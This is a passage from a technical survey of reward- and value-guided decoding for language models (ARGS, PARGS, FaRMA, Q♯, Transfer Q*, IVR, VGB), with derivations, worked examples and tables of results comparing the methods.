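where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. No unfinished text appears in this loss. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can therefore minimise it and still give any score whatsoever to a prefix. Their proof writes the score of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes the total, but many sets of contributions have the same total, and the prefix scores are the partial sums.

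In their example, the reward model scores every finished text correctly and gives every unfinished text a zero. Until the last token, steering therefore multiplies every candidate's probability by the same factor and has no effect on what the base model writes.

In the A/B example, suppose one more token after the opening finishes the text, and take $\lambda = 5$. The exact rule for the KL-regularised objective would open with A 23% of the time and produce a valid text 90% of the time. If prefixes are scored as zero, the model opens with A 90% of the time, as it would without steering. The choice of last token can still make some of these texts valid, but only 64% of all texts end up valid. In a longer text, the final token would usually do much less to correct earlier choices.

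The loss depends only on differences between the scores of finished replies, so adding 5 to all of them leaves it unchanged. But when texts vary in length, decoding also compares the end token's score, which comes from a finished text, with the scores of ordinary tokens, which come from unfinished ones. The added 5 would raise only the end token's score, so the steered model would tend to stop at the first opportunity.

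Rashid and colleagues count reward-augmented decoding among the methods with this defect. That seems wrong, because reward-augmented decoding's loss includes every prefix and so determines the prefixes' scores, regardless of the quality of the training data.

### How arbitrary the scores are in practice

The theorem covers only what the loss determines. A trained network also generalises, and a nearly finished reply closely resembles a finished one, so the network's scores for prefixes may be far from arbitrary.

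Rashid and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of human-written summaries, some of them cut short. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Their choices agreed with the reward model's 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time for summaries cut to a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, which is no better than guessing. The test used only 40 pairs, about ten per length, and people may also be bad at telling which fragment is more promising.

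*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (October 2025) gives contrary evidence. It compares a reward model's scores for partial replies with its scores for the finished replies, on 50 prompts from the helpful and harmless dataset. Replies ran to at most 128 tokens, in blocks of 32. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The scores ranked about 71% of pairs of replies in the same order after the first block and about 92% after the third (0.42 and 0.84 by Kendall's measure).

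So this reward model's prefix scores are informative, at least about its own later scores. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because by then the prefix includes at least three quarters of the reply.

The early scores matter more for steering, but at a correlation of 0.51 they account for only about a quarter of the variation in final scores. With one reply per prompt, a sample of 50 would leave the correlation uncertain, between roughly 0.27 and 0.69. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* nevertheless draws the most candidates for the first block, where scores vary most and are least predictive of the final score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that discarding a prefix is safe only if a check proves that it has no acceptable ending, which learned reward and value models generally can't do.

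### Preference training on prefixes

The repair that Rashid and colleagues propose, PARGS, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but applies it to prefixes as well. For each length $i$, training compares the first $i$ tokens of the two texts and treats the preferred text's prefix as the winner. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores then satisfy

$$\sigma\big(R(s) - R(s')\big) = P(\text{a text starting with } s \text{ beats one starting with } s'),$$

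where the probability refers to the preference dataset. If texts with one opening beat texts with another 80% of the time, their scores differ by $\log 4$, and steering with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the odds of the better opening by four.

This removes the arbitrariness, but the steered model still doesn't sample from the whole-sequence target. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete text:

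$$\frac{\pi(y \mid s_0)\,e^{\lambda (R(y) - R(s_0))}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z(s_{t-1})}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,e^{\lambda (R(sz) - R(s))}.$$

The numerator is the KL-regularised target, up to a constant. The denominator distorts this target because the $Z$ factors generally differ from one text to another. They all equal 1 if $R$ is the exact soft value, but preference training on prefixes does not ensure this. Rashid and colleagues describe the same gap as a ratio of two distributions, one optimal for texts cut off at $i$ tokens and the other for texts cut off at $i-1$. The two distributions assign different probabilities to the tokens they share. Getting the ratio from a single distribution would require a sum over all possible endings, so Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep the method fast.

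### When the losing text has the better opening

PARGS marks down a text's opening even when the text lost because of a blunder in its last sentence. Much of this error averages out over many comparisons. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on PARGS, object to the averaging itself in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*.

In their counterexample, the best text begins with X and beats a text that begins with Y, which beats two other texts that begin with X. X wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it below Y, even though the best text begins with X. They make a similar complaint about controlled decoding. If X leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and Y always leads to 4, the values of X and Y are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores Y higher even though only X can lead to 6.

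Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim. A search should prefer X, but a single draw from the base model does better on average after Y. The KL-regularised objective falls between the two. The soft value of X is about 5.3 at $\lambda = 1$, so the exact rule favours X, but it is 1.7 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so the rule favours Y. Rashid and colleagues go further and argue that a value function shouldn't depend on the base model at all. That can't be right for sampling, since the exact values are averages over the base model's continuations.

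Their alternative, FaRMA, gives each prefix the score of its best possible continuation. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished texts and a squared penalty that pushes the scores towards

$$R(s) = \max_z R(sz).$$

In the ideal limit, a prefix that can still lead to the best text scores at least as high as any other. But almost any opening can be continued into a good reply if the continuation can be arbitrarily improbable, so exact scores of this kind would barely separate good openings from bad ones. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary also favours overestimates. The network does have a practical advantage, because it scores every possible next token in one pass, while ARGS and PARGS need a separate call for each candidate.

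### Results for the two repairs

Both papers measured average reward on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, using a reward model for finished texts. The papers used different base models, so rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Summaries, 2024 | Dialogue, 2024 | Summaries, 2025 | Dialogue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
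| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | – | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best of 10 replies | 2.20 | 0.17 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | 2.05 | 1.92 |

Each average covers 100 texts, or 50 for dialogue in 2025, and most standard errors are close to 0.2. PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries in 2024, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries 73% of the time. Part of that gap arose because PARGS sampled its tokens while ARGS always took the top one. A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06. In dialogue the difference was not statistically significant, and the greedy version scored exactly the same as ARGS. In 2025, with a newer base model, the gap on summaries shrank to 0.10.

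The second and third rows are surprising given the theorem. ARGS uses supposedly arbitrary prefix scores, yet it did better in all four columns than controlled decoding, which trains its network on prefixes. A value estimate can have the right target and still be too noisy to help much.

FaRMA had the highest average reward of the four token-level methods in both 2025 tests. It generated the summaries in 5 minutes, compared with 32 for ARGS, and needed about 107 model calls per summary, compared with 657. The experiment changed both the network's design and its training target, so it doesn't show that scoring prefixes by their best continuation caused the higher rewards.

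### A value network in place of the reward model

PPO-MCTS, the tree search that Liu and colleagues ran with a value network left over from reinforcement learning, allows a more direct comparison, because they also ran the same search with the reward model. At each branch the search follows the token with the highest

$$Q(s,z) + c\,\pi(z \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(sz)},$$

where $\pi$ is here the fine-tuned model, $Q$ is the estimated value found so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much the search explores. A promising token gets more visits, but the second term shrinks as they accumulate, which sends the search elsewhere.

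When continuing a negative prompt in a positive tone, the fine-tuned model succeeded 52.4% of the time without search, 81.0% with search using the reward model, and 86.7% with search using the value network, which also gave slightly lower perplexity. The reward model therefore accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because these texts had at most 20 tokens. In dialogue, with replies of up to 256 tokens, the average reward was 1.718 without search, 1.700 with the reward model and 1.753 with the value network. These differences are small, but the reward model did not improve on generation without search.

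The value network had two advantages in this test, because it was trained on unfinished texts and its training matched the model generating the text. But when Liu and colleagues removed the search and sampled each token from a shortlist according to the value network's scores, success on the tone task dropped to 62.5% and the dialogue reward dropped to 0.895, about half the unaided model's reward.

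*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes using one network as both a reward model and a value function, by training the reward model so that its output after each token equals the expected final reward given the text so far. The final score then splits into one contribution per token, so a developer can check, for example, whether unsafe content lowers the score where it appears.

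## Q♯ and the value function that matches the whole-sequence objective

Even with a perfect value network, controlled decoding would not reach the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, because its value function $V$ does not account for the steering of later tokens. *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces $V$ with the soft value, which includes that later steering.

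### From the objective to the soft value

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over the texts that the steered model writes. The objective for a steered model $\mu$ is therefore

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[r(y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The steered model earns the reward at the end and pays a cost at each step for departing from the base model. Let $V_\beta(s)$ be the highest score that any way of continuing from prefix $s$ can reach. A finished text has no costs left to pay, so its soft value is its reward. For an unfinished text, the best next-token distribution maximises

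$$\sum_z \mu(z \mid s)\,V_\beta(sz) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

This is controlled decoding's problem for a single token, with $V_\beta$ in place of $V$. The solution is again exponential, $\mu(z \mid s) \propto \pi(z \mid s)\,e^{V_\beta(sz)/\beta}$, and the score it reaches is

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,e^{V_\beta(sz)/\beta}.$$

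Researchers call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. Solving it directly would mean working backwards from every possible text, but dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating both sides gives

$$e^{V_\beta(s)/\beta} = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,e^{V_\beta(sz)/\beta}.$$

This is the averaging law, now for the exponentiated soft value. Applying it repeatedly until the text ends leaves a plain average over the base model's completions:

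$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

The left side is the score of the best possible steered model, but the right side needs only rollouts from the base model. The result predates Q♯, and Zhou and colleagues credit several earlier papers. The rewards must be exponentiated before they are averaged. Averaging the raw rewards estimates $V$ instead, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a sampler's final reward can't in general replace the soft target.

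The derivation also requires that appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix. The rollout formula is therefore too optimistic for agents that depend on chance events outside the text. Suppose a model calls a search tool and earns a reward of 1 if the tool finds the right page, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. The model can't influence the outcome, so the call's expected reward is 0.5. The formula at $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.93, as if the model could accept a KL penalty to make the tool succeed more often.

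The soft value lies between the average reward and the highest reachable reward. It approaches $V$ when $\beta$ is large and the highest reachable reward when $\beta$ is close to zero. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search guided by the soft value maximises reward in the low-temperature limit, but can fail badly when guided by $V$.

### A constraint at temperature 0.1

For a yes-or-no constraint, $V(s)$ is the probability of success, and the exponentiated soft value depends on nothing else:

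$$e^{V_\beta(s)/\beta} = V(s)\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - V(s).$$

Suppose one token leads to success with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the soft value gives them weights of about 19,824 and 11,014, a ratio of about 1.8. Controlled decoding with the matching guidance strength, $\lambda = 10$, favours the first token by a factor of $e^{9}/e^{5}$, or about 55. If the base model gives both tokens the same probability, the optimal policy picks the first 64% of the time and controlled decoding picks it 98% of the time.

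The factor of 1.8 is also 0.9 divided by 0.5, the ratio in Bayes' rule. At this temperature, the extra $1 - V(s)$ matters only if the chance of success is around one in 22,000 or lower. So for constraints at low temperature, the rule is almost the same as FUDGE's, even though Zhou and colleagues say FUDGE does not solve the KL-regularised problem.

No single guidance strength $\lambda$ would fix controlled decoding. A $\lambda$ of about 1.5 gives the right factor for values of 0.9 and 0.5, but for values of 0.01 and 0.001 the correct factor is 9.6, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 250.

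### A tree where controlled decoding earns a tenth of the reward

Zhou and colleagues use a small decision tree to show that steering by expected reward can also lose reward. Going left always earns a reward of 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the base model picks a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and a reward of 0 otherwise. The expected reward on the right is therefore only 0.05, so controlled decoding prefers the left. As the steering gets stronger, it ends up always going left and earning 0.1.

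The optimum takes into account that the second choice will be steered too. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the right is about 1,102, against 2.7 on the left. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum always goes right and earns 1. Above a temperature $\beta$ of about 0.73, the KL penalty for forcing the lucky outcome exceeds the reward gained, and the soft value also favours the left.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that controlled decoding can end up further from the base model than the optimum. They compare $\log(1/p_L)$ for controlled decoding with $\log(1/p_R)$ for the optimum, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. This comparison omits the optimum's second choice, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3. With it, controlled decoding has the higher divergence only if the base model goes left less than about 5% of the time. The general claim still holds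 for exact values. No method can have both a higher reward and a lower divergence than the optimum, because it would score higher on the objective that the optimum maximises.

### Learning the distribution of final rewards

Q♯ trains a network to predict the distribution of final rewards when the base model completes a prefix. For a yes-or-no reward, a single probability describes that distribution, and the training loss is the same cross-entropy that FUDGE uses. For other rewards, the network predicts a probability for each of several bins that cover the reward range. Q♯ then computes the soft value from the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the predicted distribution. The temperature $\beta$ enters only in this last step, so developers can change it without retraining.

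The network could instead predict the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ directly, but it would then work for only one value of $\beta$. The targets would also vary widely, from 1 to 22,026 for rewards between 0 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Either way, the targets come from finished texts and stay fixed during training, so the method avoids the bias of bootstrapping.

The exponential makes the soft value sensitive to small errors in the predicted probability of high rewards. Suppose a prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, but the network gives a 1% probability to a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the prefix's weight is about 2.5 times too high.

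### Star graphs, where both value functions work

The first experiment uses a puzzle on which ordinary language-model training fails. A star graph has several paths leading out from a centre. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A model trained on next-token prediction learns a shortcut in which it picks a first node at random and follows that path to its end, so with five paths it is right one time in five.

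Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs and then used another 200,000 to try to remove the shortcut. The table gives the accuracies that *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) reports for this task. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and RPO is a variant of DPO.

| Method | 2 paths of length 5 | 5 paths of length 5 | 3 paths of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
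| No further training | 49.9% | 19.8% | 33.2% |
| REINFORCE | 49.2% | 13.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 0% | 0% |
| RPO | 49.7% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Controlled decoding | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Q♯ | 99.9% | 97.0% | 98.6% |

Steering with a value network solves the puzzle, but fine-tuning doesn't, probably because the shortcut is hard to unlearn. DPO scored zero on the larger graphs because it lowered the probability of both correct and wrong paths.

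On the star graph, controlled decoding did as well as Q♯ or slightly better, as the formulas predict. Once the model has written the first node, it follows the path reliably, so the probability of success is close to 1 after the right node and close to 0 after any other. When the outcome is certain, the soft value and the expected reward are equal, so this task can't distinguish between the two value functions.

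### Mathematics, where the difference is mainly in KL divergence

A partial solution to a mathematics problem can still lead to a right or wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, to test two 8-billion-parameter Llama models steered by a 1-billion-parameter value network at $\beta = 0.1$. The network scores the base model's 20 most probable tokens in a single pass.

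| Test and base model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, controlled decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is more accurate than controlled decoding in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The MATH test has 500 problems, so chance alone could produce differences of about two points. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, since Q♯'s is always less than half that of controlled decoding.

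With a yes-or-no reward, lowering the temperature moves the optimum towards exact conditioning on a correct answer, so its KL divergence from the base model never exceeds $\log(1/V(s_0))$. This limit is 0.69 for a question that the base model gets right half the time. Controlled decoding has no such limit, because with a large $\lambda$ it picks the highest-valued token at every step, and the divergence keeps growing with the length of the text. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the temperature on GSM8K, controlled decoding's accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model, while Q♯ was much less sensitive to temperature.

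Q♯'s own KL divergences are still too high for it to have reached the exact optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum's divergence is at most 6.7 on any question, but Q♯'s averages on MATH are 7.14 and 8.69. Errors in the value network probably explain the excess, though the sampling settings may have contributed.

The training method mattered about as much as the choice of value function. On validation problems, training with cross-entropy instead of squared error raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Training on every prefix of a rollout's final part, instead of just one prefix, raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points, respectively.

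The 1-billion-parameter network could also guide a much larger model. It raised the MATH accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%.

Steering helps less when users generate several solutions per problem. The value network can also score finished solutions and weight their votes. With eight solutions per problem from Llama 3, a weighted vote answered 88.5% of GSM8K problems correctly without steering and 89.2% with it. For Llama 3.1 on MATH, the figures were 59.2% and 60.6%.

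All these results depend on labels that correctly mark each answer as right or wrong. When Bobbili and colleagues replaced the labels with a reward model trained on preferences, Q♯'s accuracy on GSM8K with Llama 3 dropped from 78.4% to 67.2%, below the unsteered model's accuracy. Their own method, PITA, reached 77.1% without a reward model. It learns how often a completion would beat the one the base model writes by always choosing its most likely token.

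PITA's theory uses the soft value, with the log-odds of winning as the reward, but its implementation uses the average probability of winning instead of averaging after taking the exponential. This mismatch may help explain its high KL divergence of 6.15, which Bobbili and colleagues attribute to the source of their preference labels.

### Transfer $Q^*$ and continuations from an aligned model

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, had already objected that controlled decoding assumes unsteered continuations. They chose a different replacement, $Q^*$, the expected reward if the best possible model writes the rest with no KL penalty. To estimate it, they use a model that someone has already fine-tuned for the reward, for example with DPO. At each step, the program takes this aligned model's ten most probable tokens and has the model write a complete reply after each one.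 A reward model scores the replies, and the program samples a token in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z \mid s)\,e^{\text{score}/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature, set to 1 in the experiments.

Without a KL penalty, $Q^*$ is 1 for every prefix that has a valid ending, because the best possible model succeeds whenever success is possible. $Q^*$ therefore provides little information about a constraint. Masking uses this value estimate. Estimating value from completions written by the KL-regularised optimum doesn't help much either if the estimate includes only the reward and omits the KL penalty for steering.

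The A/B example, where the base model opens with A 90% of the time, shows the difference. The table shows the result of multiplying the base probabilities by $e^{\text{value}/\beta}$ for four different choices of value, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Value | After A | After B | Probability of opening with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, base model continues | 0.01 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Expected reward, KL-regularised optimum continues | 0.996 | 1.000 | 10% |
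| Best reachable reward ($Q^*$) | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Soft value | 0.54 | 0.93 | 85% |

The soft value gives the correct 85%. A steered model almost always succeeds after either opening, but it has to diverge much more from the base model after A, and only the soft value subtracts a penalty for that divergence.

Transfer $Q^*$ avoids the problem by applying its factor to the aligned model's probabilities instead of the base model's. If the aligned model were exactly optimal, its probabilities would already be right, and the extra factor would push them past the target. The method therefore makes sense if fine-tuning has fallen short of the optimum or if the developer wants to favour reward more strongly.

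If the available model was aligned to a different reward $r'$, the program reweights each completion by a factor proportional to $e^{(r - r')/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the fine-tuning temperature. In tests with artificially altered rewards, reweighting the completions earned more reward than using them unchanged.

Chakraborty and colleagues also bound the gap between the method's expected reward and the highest possible one. The gap is at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reward-maximising model from the original model, minus a term that depends on $\alpha$. The bound can be very loose. If the original model gives the best reply a probability of $e^{-100}$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first term is 10, even though the gap cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

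In three experiments with 300 prompts each, GPT-4 judged the replies at least as good as those of the aligned DPO model 70% to 77% of the time, and at least as good as those of controlled decoding 65% to 67% of the time. The controlled decoding in this comparison had no trained value network.

Writing ten full replies for every token also takes a lot of computation. A 200-token reply would require about 200,000 tokens of continuations, and each candidate would still get only one noisy score. Later researchers have built on the idea. For example, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) estimates value with Transfer $Q^*$ when balancing several rewards.

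### Distribution shift

Steering makes some rare prefixes common, but a value network trained on the base model's texts has had few examples of them. In the A/B example, only 10% of the training texts begin with B, but 85% of the optimum's texts do.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the shortfall of a steered model $\mu$, which is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum $\pi^*$, into a cost for each token:

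$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_{t-1})\big).$$

The average is over texts that the steered model writes, so a mistake at a prefix matters only if the steered model can reach that prefix. Mistakes at prefixes it reaches often can matter a lot, even if the base model rarely writes them.

Q♯ addresses this by collecting new training data from steered prefixes. For each training text, the current steered model writes up to a randomly chosen step, the base model finishes the text, and the network learns from every prefix after the switch. The approach follows DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm that collects an expert's corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches.

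The base model always generates the ending, so the final reward remains a valid sample for the value function however the prefix was generated. The new data change the prefixes the network trains on, but not the quantity it estimates. In each round, the network trains from scratch on the old and new data together. A second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

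Zhou and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of this loop converges to the optimum. For yes-or-no rewards, the total shortfall over $K$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$A\left(\sqrt{L \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]} + L \max \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the vocabulary size and $p$ is the probability of success after the chosen token. $L$ measures how quickly the network's training procedure learns and can stay nearly constant as data accumulate. If $p$ stays away from zero, the total grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities, but not the stronger conditions that bootstrapping methods usually require.

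The ratio $(1-p)/p$ is 1 when the chance of success is 50% and 99 when it is 1%, so learning is slow when success is rare. This formula is infinite for most tasks because a finished wrong answer has $p = 0$, but the theorem's general form replaces $1/p$ with a quantity that can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is still 22,026. The theorem proves convergence, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens as a further multiplier, it doesn't explain why two rounds were enough in practice.

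### Iterative Value Refinement

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, which appeared at ACL in July 2026, Liu and colleagues call their round-by-round training Iterative Value Refinement (IVR).

The exploration step samples several replies per prompt and trains the network on their final rewards, as CD-FUDGE does. An earlier version of the paper, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), presents this as a way to reduce the variance of the estimates. But the replies soon diverge, so most prefixes still get only one label and the averaging across replies is mostly indirect.

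The refinement loop then collects the next batch of replies from the steered model, at $\lambda = 2$. To save time, the program runs the network only every two tokens for summaries and every four for dialogue. In dialogue, running it at every token took 4.4 times as long.

Unlike Q♯, IVR uses the steered model to finish the text, which corrects controlled decoding's mistake in the decision tree. After the first round, the right-hand branch has a value of 0.05, against 0.1 on the left. At $\lambda = 2$, the steered model picks the reward of 1 at the second choice 28% of the time instead of 5%, so in the next round the right-hand branch's value rises to 0.28 and exceeds the left's. Q♯ would rank the right-hand branch higher in the first round, using the soft value alone. IVR's estimate also omits the KL penalty, so there is no reason to expect the loop to end at the KL-regularised optimum.

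Liu and colleagues tested IVR on summaries of Reddit posts and on multi-turn dialogue, using 300 test examples for each. They measured the average reward from a beam search that repeatedly extends several partial replies and keeps those with the highest values. VAS is a 2024 method that trains its network partly on bootstrapped targets.

| Source of the values | Reward, summaries | Reward, dialogue |
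|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| IVR, exploration only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, exploration and refinement | 4.30 | 3.1 |

Unsteered summaries scored 3.2, so most of the improvement in summarization came from using a trained value network. Refinement added only 0.05 there, compared with 0.3 in dialogue. Beam search selects for high rewards, so these figures don't show whether the method samples from the right distribution.

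Liu and colleagues also sampled replies at different guidance strengths and compared rewards at equal KL divergence. For summaries, IVR reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while every other method stayed below 3.2. In dialogue, IVR reached 1.75 at a divergence of 0.3. VAS reached about 1.5, FUDGE reached about 1.3, and DPO levelled off at 1.65.

In the ablations, which were all on dialogue, more replies per prompt raised the reward, but going from four to five made little difference. The average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Since a fifth base-model reply hardly helped, the gain in the second round probably came from the steered texts rather than from having more data.

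The extra rounds increase the computation needed for training. Liu and colleagues estimate that IVR needs eight times as much computation per training batch as FUDGE or VAS, but half as much as DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, IVR's replies beat the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO's and 64.9% for FUDGE's.

A value network trained on one model's replies also worked for models of other sizes. On an instruction-following task, Liu and colleagues trained the network on replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then used it to guide that model and two others. The average reward rose from 1.6 to 13.3 for the 3-billion-parameter model, from −7.7 to 3.8 for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 7.7 to 20.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

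In a safety test, the choice of training data mattered more than whether the data came from the model being steered. Liu and colleagues trained one value network on replies from a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on replies from a version without safety training. They used each network to steer both models on 200 prompts designed to get around safety training.

| Model being steered | Safe replies, unsteered | Network from the safety-trained model | Network from the uncensored model |
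|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

Training on the uncensored model's replies produced the better network for both models, although the difference for the safety-trained model was fewer than three prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the uncensored model's replies were more varied. A related explanation is that a safety-trained model rarely writes harmful text, so its replies give the network few examples of what to steer away from.

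## VGB and the growth of small value errors over a long text

Better training data reduce a value network's errors, but some error always remains, and the sampler uses the network at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues construct value estimates that look accurate at every prefix but still lead to finished texts that drift further from the target as they get longer. Their remedy is VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), an algorithm that sometimes erases the last token instead of adding another.

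### A slight preference for one letter

In the first example, the base model writes $T$ letters, each a, b or c with equal probability. A text is valid if it contains no c. When $k$ letters remain, every prefix without a c has a value of $(2/3)^k$, so the exact rule never writes c and chooses a and b with equal probability.

Now suppose the estimates are correct except for prefixes that end in a, where they are too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. At every step the steered model then writes a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 52.4%. Every text is still valid, and the bias would be hard to notice in a short text, but it adds up in longer ones.

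| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838 | 20 | 0.66 |

The shift in the average grows in proportion to the length $T$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The total variation distance therefore grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ until the two distributions hardly overlap. Keeping the distance constant for a text four times as long requires halving the error in the estimates.

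Larger errors distort the output far more. If the estimates double the value of prefixes that end in the letter a, the steered model chooses that letter two times out of three. Texts of 400 letters with at most 200 a's make up just over half of the target distribution, but the steered model is at least 17 billion times less likely to produce each of them than it should be.

### An estimate that comes one step late

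In the second example, the base model writes $T$ digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s, and the temperature is $\beta = 1/T$. Under the KL-regularised optimum, each digit is a 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%.

The estimate for each prefix is the exact value (here the expected exponentiated reward) of the prefix one digit earlier. It is always within a factor of two of the true value, about a third too low after a 1 and 1.86 times the true value after a 0. Because the estimate ignores the latest digit, it is the same for both candidates for that digit, so steering leaves their probabilities at 50% each. The steered model scores 0.50 on the objective, compared with an optimum of 0.62.

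The late estimate can't help choose a digit, but one step later it indicates whether the choice was good. A sampler that only adds tokens can't use this information.

### Ratios matter more than differences

The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the true value. In the earlier A/B example, estimating the value after A as 0.03 instead of 0.01 raises A's probability from 0.153 to 0.351.

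Value networks usually learn by regression, which minimises the squared error averaged over the base model's texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that several natural error measures of this kind can be tiny even when the value estimates are useless.

A bound on the absolute error isn't enough. Suppose that only one string of 40 bits is valid, all strings are equally likely, and the estimate is 0 for every prefix of up to 20 bits and exact after that. No prefix of up to 20 bits has a value above about one in a million, so the error never exceeds that. But the sampler has no guidance for the first 20 bits, so it has about a million 20-bit prefixes to try.

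Measuring ratios doesn't help either if they are averaged over the base model's texts, because the base model may hardly ever write the openings that are likely under the target. In one construction, the target puts at least half of its probability on a single string, and the estimates contain no information about the second half of that string. If the string is 40 bits long, the average ratio of true to estimated value is still within one millionth of 1, but an algorithm that has only the estimates and can't check finished texts would find the string about once in a million attempts.

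A small average squared error in the estimated soft value is also not enough, even if the average is small over both the base model's texts and the target's, and the same is true of any other fixed power of the error. A few prefixes with very wrong estimates contribute little to such an average, but texts that begin with them can make up a large part of the target.

A sufficient condition for VGB is that the ratios $\hat V/V$ and $V/\hat V$ are both close to 1 or below it on average over the target's texts. The second ratio becomes very large when the estimate for a promising prefix is close to zero, so the condition rules out such underestimates, which a small squared error does not.

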